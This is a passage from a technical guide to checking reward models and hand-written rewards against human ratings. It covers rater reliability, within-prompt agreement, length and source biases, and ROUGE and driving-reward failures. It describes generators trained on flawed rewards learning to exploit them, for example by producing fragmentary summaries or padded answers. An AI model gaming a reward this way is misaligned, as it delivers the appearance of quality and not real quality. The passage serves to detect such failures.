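| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A measured correlation of 0.6 is therefore more impressive with one rater than with ten. A hand-built reward that always gives the same output the same score has no random noise, but a language model judge may score the same output differently each time. If the judge's reliability is 0.8, the limit on the correlation with three raters falls from 0.87 to 0.77.

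A reliability of 0.5 for a single rater is realistic. *ReVi* (2026), on a system that makes recap videos, reports agreement between 0.46 and 0.62 on its three rating questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An agreement check depends on individual outputs, and Riley and colleagues' professional translators agreed less on single documents than on the overall ranking of systems. For translations into German, the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.40 on one document and 0.69 over all the documents they shared.

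Range restriction lowers reliability because the real differences between outputs shrink while the rating noise stays the same. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula that links reliability in a narrow group to reliability in the full range. If three raters reach 0.75 over the full range and the sample has only 70% of the full spread, the formula gives a reliability of 1 − 0.25 / 0.7², or about 0.49.

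Developers should report the measured correlation with the reliability beside it. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability is meant to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when reliability is low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, where the true correlation was 0.80, corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

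The formulas also assume that the errors are independent. If the raters and the reward both give longer outputs higher scores regardless of quality, the measured correlation will be too high, and adding raters with the same bias won't help.

### When people disagree or see little difference

Most datasets have too few ratings per output to show whether disagreement is noise or a real difference in taste. Jiang and colleagues took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and collected 25 ratings of each response on a scale from 1 to 5, for 18,750 ratings in all. They also collected 12,500 judgements of which of two responses was better. They compared the average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four language-model judges, and with how predictable each response was under 56 language models.

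All three kinds of score correlated much less with human ratings on responses that people had rated about equally, and on those where people disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mostly from clear-cut examples. They also point out that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so training can favour one good answer over another for no reason.

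Part of the drop occurs because both groups cover a narrow range of average ratings, which would lower the correlation even for a reward that was equally accurate everywhere. Responses with similar ratings cover a narrow range by definition. Responses that people disagree about tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, because an average near 1 or 5 requires agreement. The problem still matters in practice, because a generator that already writes well will produce many outputs of similar quality.

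Removing disputed outputs would hide this problem. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair of responses and dropped the pairs where even those differed widely, which raised agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.843. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model on clean examples, but in an agreement check it would remove many of the hardest cases and make the reward look better.

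### More outputs or more raters?

Studies give conflicting advice on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, to cover as many items as possible. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. But Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common ways of comparing two models. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain much of the conflict. More items help when the aim is to match the majority opinion, but capturing the full range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

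An agreement check usually needs only the average opinion, which favours rating more outputs over collecting more ratings of each. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, each rater's reliability is 0.5 and 960 ratings are available. Rating 960 outputs once gives an expected correlation of 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.03. Rating 320 outputs three times gives 0.52 with a standard error of about 0.04, which is slightly less precise relative to the size of the correlation. But raters' reliability can't be estimated from single ratings, which also put more outputs at the wrong level. Three raters per output is a sensible compromise.

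### An example design and its cost

With 40 prompts, 8 outputs per prompt and 3 raters, the check needs 960 ratings. The eight outputs could be divided as follows:

| Outputs per prompt | Where they come from | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Random draws from the generator | 240 | Main correlation |
| 1 | A weaker version of the generator | 40 | Filling the low rating levels |
| 1 | The highest reward among 64 extra draws | 40 | Finding outputs that the reward overrates |

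Ragano and colleagues found that correlations typically stabilize at about 100 items or more, so 240 random draws are enough to estimate the overall correlation. The correlation across six outputs for a single prompt is very noisy, but averaging the correlations from 40 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.07 for a reward that is unrelated to the ratings. If 5% of the highest-reward outputs have a fault, the 40 in the sample have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty output.

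All three raters should score all 320 outputs, so that differences in how harshly they rate affect every output equally. The margin of error must still account for having only three raters, because three people who share an unusual taste would agree with each other and still mislead the developers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that when the same people rate many items, treating each rating as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

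The cost depends mostly on how long each output takes to judge. For *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, three postgraduates scored responses for $0.05 each, at an expected 20 seconds per response. At that rate, 960 ratings take 5 hours and 20 minutes and cost $48. At a minute per rating and $20 an hour, they take 16 hours and cost $320. If the outputs are interactive pages that take five minutes each to rate, the same number of ratings would take 80 hours and cost $1,600. Using two raters instead of three would cut the time and cost by a third, but it would also lower the limit for a perfect reward from 0.87 to 0.82.

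## How is reward plotted at each rating level, and which numbers belong beside the plot?

Once every output in the sample has a human rating and a reward, developers can plot the rewards in columns, one for each rating level. The plot shows whether the reward rises with quality and where on the scale it stops rising. It doesn't show how certain the result is, and it mixes outputs for different prompts. Developers therefore also need correlations, confidence intervals and, above all, a measure of within-prompt agreement, or how well the reward orders outputs for the same prompt.

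### Drawing the plot

The horizontal axis shows the rating levels and the vertical axis shows the reward. If three people gave each output a whole-number rating, the output goes in the column for their median rating, which is always a whole number. An average such as 3.33 falls between columns but keeps more information, so the correlations should use averages. Outputs that developers picked for their high reward need a separate colour or a separate plot.

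Each output can appear as a point, shifted slightly sideways so that the points don't overlap. In a crowded column, a box or a violin makes the pattern easier to see. A box covers the middle half of the rewards, with a line at the median. A violin can reveal two clusters of rewards that a box would show only as a wide spread.

A violin plot is misleading when a level has few outputs. Software draws it by replacing each reward with a smooth hump and adding the humps together. With only four outputs, the outline depends mostly on how wide the software makes the humps, and it can extend above the highest possible reward. Many programs also draw every violin equally wide by default, so a level with four outputs looks as well supported as one with 200. A box plot is little better, since with five outputs its five numbers are simply the five rewards. For levels with fewer than about 20 outputs,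 showing only the points and the median is safer.

The number of outputs belongs under each column, because medians of small groups are unreliable. If two levels hold five outputs each and the rewards are roughly normal, the difference between their medians has a standard error of about 0.76 standard deviations. With 50 outputs each, it falls to 0.25. A difference of half a standard deviation is therefore only just convincing with 50 outputs per level, and could easily be chance with five.

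Counts also matter because the plot shows the rewards that good outputs get, but not what share of high-reward outputs are good. Training makes high-reward outputs more common, whether or not they are good. Suppose level 5 holds 10 outputs, all with rewards above 0.9, and level 2 holds 200 outputs with a median reward of 0.3, 20 of them above 0.9. The medians are far apart, but two-thirds of the outputs with rewards above 0.9 are poor.

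A separate plot for each rater is also useful if the raters each scored enough outputs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) includes such plots for eight people who rated behaviour in a simulated task. The plots show the task's own score at each rating level. The raters used different numbers of levels, and used them very unevenly. Combining ratings like these into one plot could blur a pattern that is clear for each person.

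### Recognising the patterns

The medians in this table are invented, for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Median reward at levels 1 to 5 | What it means for training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | The reward tends to favour better outputs across the scale |
| Flat stretch | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.70 | It gives no guidance between levels 2 and 4 |
| Ceiling | 0.30, 0.65, 0.95, 0.97, 0.97 | It can't push the generator beyond acceptable outputs |
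| Reversal | 0.20, 0.45, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 | It pushes the generator away from the best outputs |
| Heavy overlap | 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, with most rewards between 0.2 and 0.8 | It is right on average but often wrong about two particular outputs |

A ceiling is a flat stretch at the top, where scores cluster near the highest value. Developers can often spot one with a histogram of the rewards before paying any raters. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the scores from 1 to 10 that four language models gave to proposed solutions of research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores mostly near 10. The clustering was worse for the larger Qwen3 model, so a larger judge does not always distinguish better between solutions.

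A ceiling does more harm when scoring is inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models score each response ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the most frequent score for that response. The judges gave high scores to both good and bad responses, so these small inconsistencies could easily change how the responses ranked.

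The human ratings can also have a ceiling. If raters gave most outputs a 5, the counts will show it, and the plot can't show whether the reward separates good outputs from excellent ones. The reward may be fine, so the remedy is a harder rating scale or a wider sample.

The same type of reward can rise steadily with human ratings on one task and reverse on another. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) estimated the quality of outputs from the scores of seven language-model judges and plotted each judge's median estimate at each human score. For the coherence of written summaries, the medians rose for all seven judges, though at different rates. For the visual quality of edited images, the medians levelled off or fell. Choi and colleagues interpret different slopes as a difference in scale, which rescaling might correct,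 and levelling off or falling as a sign that judges and people are assessing different things, which rescaling can't correct.

A reversal based on only a few outputs may be due to chance. If the level has many outputs, developers should read the low-reward ones, because the cause is often visible there, as it was with the two-step questions in Xie and colleagues' study.

### How much overlap is too much?

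Medians can rise in perfect order while the columns overlap so much that the reward is often wrong about individual outputs. If the rewards at two levels are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and d is the gap between the means in standard deviations, then

P(the better output has the higher reward) = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two independent rewards varies more than either reward alone. For a gap of half a standard deviation, it gives Φ(0.354), or 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

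If the mean reward rises by half a standard deviation at every level, the chances are:

| Levels apart | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that the better output has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 76% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 92% |

With equal numbers of outputs at five levels, this reward would have a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings. Many developers would call that good, but much of the correlation comes from separating level 1 from level 5. Outputs for the same prompt are more often one or two levels apart, so the first two rows matter most for training.

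Whether ordering 64% of pairs correctly is enough depends on what causes the errors. If they are random, they partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, and the generator still improves, but more slowly. If they occur because the reward favours padding, training will increase the padding. The best way to find the cause is to read the pairs that the reward puts in the wrong order.

### Llama 2's plot

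A well-known example comes from *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta built its Llama 2 chat models using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To test these reward models, Meta had three annotators rate each answer to a set of prompts on a seven-point scale. The plots show the average reward at each rating, with a shaded band of one standard deviation on either side.

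Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences overall. They had trained these models only to choose between two answers, so they took this as evidence that the score of a single answer was also meaningful. They needed such scores because they used the average reward as a cheap way to compare successive versions of the chat model. They warned that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, so they also compared their rewards with those from a more general reward model and had people evaluate the major versions. They had not seen the measures diverge.

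The conclusion is reasonable for comparing versions, which depends on averages over many prompts, but we can infer less from it about how well the reward ranks answers to the same prompt. Another test in the same paper measured this using pairs of answers. Three variants of the helpfulness reward model chose the answer that people preferred in about 80% of pairs when people thought it significantly better, but in only 60% when they thought it slightly better and 55% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. The average was about 63%, and disagreement among annotators accounts for some of the shortfall.

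As the chat model improved over successive rounds of data collection, annotators also reported little difference between the answers in a growing share of pairs. A plot from an early round would therefore overstate how useful the reward is later.

A mean with a band also hides how rewards are distributed at each rating level. One training variant, which pushed scores further apart when people had a stronger preference, split the rewards into a high cluster and a low one. If half the answers at a level score near 0 and half near 1, the mean is about 0.5, a score almost none of them received. Individual points or a violin plot would show the split.

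### Correlations and a test for trend

Several numbers can summarise the plot. These eight invented outputs, two for each of four prompts, show how to calculate them:

| Prompt | First output: rating, reward | Second output: rating, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.25 | 2, 0.20 |
| 2 | 2, 0.45 | 3, 0.40 |
| 3 | 3, 0.65 | 4, 0.60 |
| 4 | 4, 0.85 | 5, 0.80 |

The median rewards at levels 1 to 5 are 0.25, 0.325, 0.525, 0.725 and 0.80, so the median rises at every level.

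Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

Pearson = average of (rating − mean rating) × (reward − mean reward) / (standard deviation of ratings × standard deviation of rewards)

Pearson's correlation for the eight outputs is 0.86. Spearman's correlation, which is 0.81 here, applies the same formula to ranks, with tied outputs sharing their average rank. It reaches 1 for any reward that puts the outputs in the same order as the human ratings, even if the rewards are unevenly spaced.

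Spearman's and Pearson's correlations can move in opposite directions. When *CogEvol* revised the prompts for its judge, Spearman's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.741 to 0.749, while Pearson's fell from 0.715 to 0.675. The judge ranked the pages about as well as before, but its rewards had a weaker linear relationship with the ratings. GRPO's advantages depend on the spacing of rewards as well as their order, so developers should report both correlations.

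Kendall's tau-b is based on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the higher-rated output has the higher reward, and discordant if it has the lower one:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on rating, and T₂ is the number tied only on reward. The eight outputs form 28 pairs, of which 21 are concordant, 4 are discordant and 3 are tied on rating. Tau-b is therefore 17 / √(28 × 25), or 0.64. If the reward has no ties, ties on rating keep tau-b below 1 even when the reward orders every pair with different ratings correctly. With equal numbers of outputs at each of five rating levels, the maximum is then about 0.89.

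The same counts give the chance that the higher-rated of two outputs gets the higher reward, which is C / (C + D) = 21 / 25 = 84%. This is probably the easiest of these numbers to explain. If two differently rated outputs get the same reward, the pair should count as half right, because the reward is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Leaving such pairs out can make a coarse reward look much better than it is.

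The Jonckheere–Terpstra test asks whether a rise across ordered groups could be due to chance. It counts the pairs from different levels in which the higher level has the higher reward, which is C again. If reward and rating were unrelated, and the sample had N outputs with n at each level, the expected count would be

expected count = (N² − sum of n²) / 4

For the eight outputs, the expected count if there were no trend is (64 − 14) / 4 = 12.5, with a standard deviation of 3.95. The actual count of 21 is more than two standard deviations higher. With no trend, the chance of a count at least that high is about 2%, so the upward trend is significant at the usual 5% level.

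### When every number looks good and the reward is wrong

For every one of the four prompts, the reward is higher for the worse output.

| Measure | All eight outputs | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.86 | −1 |
| Spearman | 0.81 | −1 |
| Tau-b | 0.64 | −1 |
| Chance that the higher-rated output gets the higher reward | 84% | 0% |

The good results come from comparing outputs for different prompts. Both outputs for prompt 4 have high ratings and high rewards, perhaps because the prompt is easy. GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt. For prompt 1, the mean reward is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the output rated 1 gets an advantage of +1 and the output rated 2 gets −1. The other three prompts also give +1 to the worse output and −1 to the better one. The rewards differ by only 0.05 for each prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages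 as large as they would be for a wider gap, so GRPO favors the worse output just as strongly.

Suppose the generator could produce only these two outputs for each prompt and initially chose each half the time. Its average reward would be 0.525 and its average rating 3.0. If it were trained until it always chose the higher-reward output, the average reward would rise to 0.55 and the average rating would fall to 2.5.

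High overall agreement can hide weak agreement among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over all answers, but 0.27 within prompts. Picking the highest-scored answer, with ties broken at random, found the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as a stand-in for true quality, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

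A short calculation shows how little of the 0.47 came from within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

overall = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. If GPT-5 could not rank answers to the same prompt at all, the overall correlation would drop only from 0.47 to 0.41.

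Ties were another weakness. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs that shared a prompt. It agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs without ties, or 55.2% of all pairs if ties count as half right.

Five other judges, tested on a sample of 500 prompts, also had lower correlations within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.70 within prompts and 0.87 overall, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.23 within prompts and 0.31 overall. Another trial was closer to training conditions because all the answers came from one generator. Its overall correlation was 0.70, but choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice. The exact percentage is unreliable because the trial had only 24 prompts and used another language model's scores as the reference.

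To measure within-prompt agreement, developers can subtract each prompt's mean rating from its outputs' ratings and its mean reward from their rewards, then plot the reward differences against the rating differences. For the eight outputs, this gives four points at a rating difference of −0.5 and a reward difference of +0.025, and four at +0.5 and −0.025, so it is obvious that the reward favors the lower-rated outputs within each prompt. The correlation between the differences is the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg used.

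Developers can also calculate tau-b for each prompt and average the results, which gives every prompt equal weight. Tau-b is undefined if all the outputs for a prompt have the same rating or all have the same reward, because the formula divides by zero. Prompts with equal ratings can't be used to measure agreement, so developers can leave them out and report how many there were. If the ratings differ but the rewards are equal, the reward has failed to distinguish the outputs, so the prompt should count as zero.

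To test for a trend while ignoring differences between prompts, developers can shuffle the rewards among each prompt's outputs, recount the concordant within-prompt pairs, and repeat this a few thousand times. The reward passes if its actual count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts. In the eight-output example, the actual count is zero, the lowest possible.

### Resampling whole prompts

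A correlation needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the correlation. After 1,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap should resample whole prompts. With 40 prompts, each resample draws 40 at random with replacement and includes all the outputs for each one. Drawing single outputs would treat eight answers to an easy prompt as independent evidence, which usually makes the confidence interval for the overall correlation too narrow. It would also break up the groups needed to calculate within-prompt agreement.

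Landesberg's interval for the within-prompt correlation, calculated this way, runs from 0.234 to 0.297, which is narrow because there were 5,000 prompts. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so 40 similar prompts would give an interval of about 0.35 on either side, too wide to distinguish the correlation of 0.27 from zero. The simple calculation for the 40-prompt design, with six random outputs each, gave a standard error of 0.07, which implies a much narrower interval. Part of the difference arises because Landesberg had four outputs per prompt, and another likely cause is that a few prompts with large differences between their answers dominate the result. Developers should check the interval after rating the first 40 prompts and add more if it is too wide to support a decision.

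Intervals also help show when two rewards are too close to rank. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.340 with human ratings (interval 0.178 to 0.491) and LLaMA-3-8B had 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405), so either judge could be the better one. Overlap alone isn't conclusive, because both judges scored the same outputs and share much of their error. A better test is to calculate the difference between the two correlations in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for that difference excludes zero.

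The same two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, higher than either did with people. Agreement between two automatic judges therefore can't replace human ratings, because the judges may share the same faults.

### Does the reward only track length?

Even when a reward agrees well with human ratings within each prompt, it can do so for the wrong reason. If better answers tend to be longer, a reward that counts words will agree with the ratings until training leads the generator to produce long, empty answers.

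Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate in a sample. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs deliberately generated at different quality levels. The longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges picked the higher-quality one in 66.9%. A reward that only counted words would therefore have matched the intended quality levels more often than the human judges did.

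To check whether a reward depends mostly on length, developers can plot it against word count, with a different colour for each rating level. If the colours form separate bands, the reward responds to quality at any given length. If the colours mix and reward rises with word count, it responds mostly to length. For images or web pages, developers can use the number of objects or the file size instead of word count.

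The most direct test of whether a reward relies on length takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and splits them by whether the better output is longer or shorter. Suppose the better output is longer in 70 of 100 pairs, and the reward scores it higher in 69 of those 70 but in only 6 of the other 30. Its overall agreement is 75%, above the 70% that a word count would get, but its poor agreement when the better output is shorter shows that it is little more than a word count.

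Partial correlation gives a single number for the same purpose:

partial correlation = (r(reward, rating) − r(reward, length) × r(rating, length)) / √((1 − r(reward, length)²) × (1 − r(rating, length)²))

If the reward correlates at 0.5 with ratings and 0.7 with length, and ratings correlate at 0.6 with length, then controlling for length leaves a partial correlation of only 0.08 / 0.57, or 0.14, between reward and ratings. This figure may undervalue the reward, since a longer answer can be better because it contains more useful material. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that length influences human preferences themselves, so the ratings may be biased toward length too.

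A learned reward can favour answers that are too long or too short. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers, short correct answers and padded correct answers. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the others under 190. An older model did no better than chance at choosing between a short correct answer and a wrong one, but it usually preferred a padded correct answer to a wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded. A reward that penalises length would push a generator towards answers that are too short.

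The correlation with length should also be calculated within prompts, since a large overall correlation can arise just because some prompts call for longer answers. On a varied set of prompts, Fein and colleagues found that reward and length had an overall rank correlation of 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for one of the newer ones. On other prompts, with 64 answers each, the absolute within-prompt correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. The overall and within-prompt figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts differ.

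Rewards built from checklists can have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on GRPO with such rewards, in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that required something to be present. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria, but there was no such tendency for criteria that required something to be absent.

### Does it only recognise the source?

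If a sample mixes outputs from several generators, each generator needs its own plot. Suppose a weak generator's outputs have ratings from 1 to 3 and rewards around 0.3, and a strong generator's have ratings from 3 to 5 and rewards around 0.7. Within each generator, the reward doesn't rise with the rating. But in a combined plot, the median reward goes from 0.3 at levels 1 and 2 to about 0.5 at level 3 and 0.7 at levels 4 and 5, so the reward appears to track the ratings. Training on this reward can't help either generator improve, because it only reflects which generator produced the output.

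Many samples have this structure. The 128 pages in CogEvol's check came from a small generator before reinforcement learning and a large, much stronger one, so the overall correlation partly measures how well the reward separates the two. Landesberg's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when the sample included answers from a model instructed to be unhelpful, though GPT-5 was no better at ranking the original answers. The correlation within a single source will usually be lower than the overall one, partly because a single source covers a narrower range of quality, but the plot should still rise.

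Separate plots for each model can also reveal favouritism, where one model's outputs get higher rewards than other models' outputs with the same rating. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates how much language-model judges favour their own outputs and those of related models by comparing the average scores that judges and people gave each model's outputs. If people rate two generators equally and the judge scores one half a point higher, the difference is probably bias.

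Without human ratings, developers can still compare several reward models on the same outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) did this with eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the outputs of the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models did. All the reward models scored the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the pattern.

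Favouritism can affect training even when all the outputs come from one generator, because the generator's style can drift towards whatever the reward favours. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable 4,800 responses were to that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, some positive and some negative.

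Some reward models are trained to rank images by their source. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of image and video generators, describes one that learned from pairs of images without any human ratings. The developers assumed that a real photograph or artwork from their curated collection was better than an image from the fine-tuned generator, which in turn was better than one from an earlier version. According to the report, training on this reward made images more realistic. But a reward model can learn the assumed order by detecting small traces of machine generation that no viewer would notice or care about. Testing for this would require human ratings of a few hundred images, all from the fine-tuned generator, to see whether the reward rises with the ratings.

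## How is a hand-written reward checked?

A hand-written reward needs the same check against human ratings as a learned one, although a few invented examples, such as the four kinds of driving, can expose some faults sooner.

### Word overlap as a reward for summaries

In the late 2010s, the most widely used reward for training summarisers was ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. Whereas ROUGE-1 counts all the shared words, ROUGE-L counts only those in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing by length stops long summaries from winning by default:

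score = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "storm closes three schools in Leeds".

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| three schools in Leeds closed by storm | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| bad weather shuts a trio of Leeds schools | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| in storm Leeds three schools closes | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The third summary is gibberish, but it beats the second, which is a fair paraphrase, on both measures.

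Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, warned that a generator could raise its ROUGE score without writing better summaries. They trained a news summariser in three ways: by imitating the reference summaries, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and by both at once. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L (0–100) | Readability | Relevance |
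|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE score and the worst summaries. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and a string of stray full stops, yet it had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 41.58 for the imitation version. Combining the reward with imitation gave the best ratings, so even a poor reward can be useful when something else keeps the text readable.

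### Checking ROUGE against ratings

Researchers trusted ROUGE because its average over many documents ranked whole summarisation systems reliably. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that reinforcement learning needs a reward that can rank several summaries of the same document. Before training any generator of their own, they tested whether ROUGE could do this, using existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. The summaries covered 500 news articles, each with one summary by a person and four by different generators. Five workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

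Rank correlations with the human ratings were only 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 (which counts shared word pairs) and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues also plotted the distribution of reward at each human rating, as Xie and colleagues did for questions a year later. Summaries with the highest possible average rating had about the same ROUGE-2 scores as lower-rated ones, so rewarding a generator for ROUGE-2 would do little to steer it toward the best summaries.

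The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores met this standard. Barring ties, at most two summaries in five could meet it, so random picks might have been right almost as often.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the same kind of ratings, using the language model BERT to represent the article and the summary. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings on summaries held out from training. This rules out noisy ratings as the main reason for ROUGE's low correlation, since the noise would have lowered the reward model's correlation too.

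To see whether the difference mattered, Böhm and colleagues trained an existing summariser on each reward. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.006) despite the small sample. The ROUGE-1 score was lower with the learned reward (39.2) than with ROUGE (40.9), so a developer who judged by ROUGE would have kept the generator that people rated lower.

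Most large collections have only one reference summary per article, and a good summary may use other words, which can lower its ROUGE score. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) tested whether this explains ROUGE's weak correlation with human judgement by comparing summaries with one, five and ten references. The correlation remained weak, except for systems that copy whole sentences from the article, where it was moderate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) later weakened even the case for using ROUGE to rank systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, they showed that it poorly separates systems with close scores.

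### Other text measures, and a check that expires

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. They found that ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. Some of the rated summaries came from the generator trained on ROUGE-L, so these figures may understate how well the reward agreed with people before training.

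Earlier researchers had tried to discourage copying by rewarding novelty, the share of word sequences in a summary that don't appear in the article. Novelty did worse against the same ratings. Its correlation was −0.13 with readability and −0.10 with relevance, so people tended to rate more novel summaries slightly lower on both.

The best measure that Scialom and colleagues tested turned sentences from the article into fill-in-the-blank questions and scored a summary by how confidently a question-answering model found the right answers in it. Its scores correlated at 0.33 with human ratings of readability and 0.31 with ratings of relevance. They combined this measure, a related one and ROUGE-L into two versions of a reward, one with equal weights and one with weights fitted to the human ratings. Three people then rated summaries of 50 new articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

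| Reward | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three measures, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three measures, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The last two rows differ only in the weights. Fitting the weights to the ratings recovered almost all the lost readability and reduced relevance only slightly. Developers often choose weights by intuition, but they can also test them on a rated sample.

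A hand-written reward can pass a check on one generator and fail on a better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with human labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from generators trained by imitation. On summaries from a generator trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the learned rewards still agreed with labellers on 62%. These summaries had improved beyond the point where word overlap could separate them. The researchers also generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when the score was ROUGE than when it was a learned reward. A hand-written reward therefore needs a new check for a stronger generator, as well as for a new task.

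### Driving rewards that favour a crash

For an agent, people have to rate a whole sequence of behaviour, such as a full trip by a program that drives a car. The agent receives a reward at every step, and training raises the return, which is the sum of those rewards over the trip. Rating single steps could also miss a failure, because each step can look good even when the trip ends in a crash.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies a preference-order test to published rewards. It compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Nine rewards came with enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

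This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it has earned 50 points and ends with 30, while the parked car gets 0.

The researchers collected no ratings for this test and instead assumed that any reasonable group would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. That assumption is safe enough for such an extreme pair, but not for a choice between a fast, jerky ride and a slow, smooth one, where passengers may disagree with engineers and with each other. Passing the test also shows only that the reward ranks one easy pair correctly.

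### How much risk does the reward accept?

A reward can rank success above parking, and parking above a crash, and still encourage reckless driving. The indifference test finds the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

break-even success rate = (return for parking − return for a crash) / (return for success − return for a crash)

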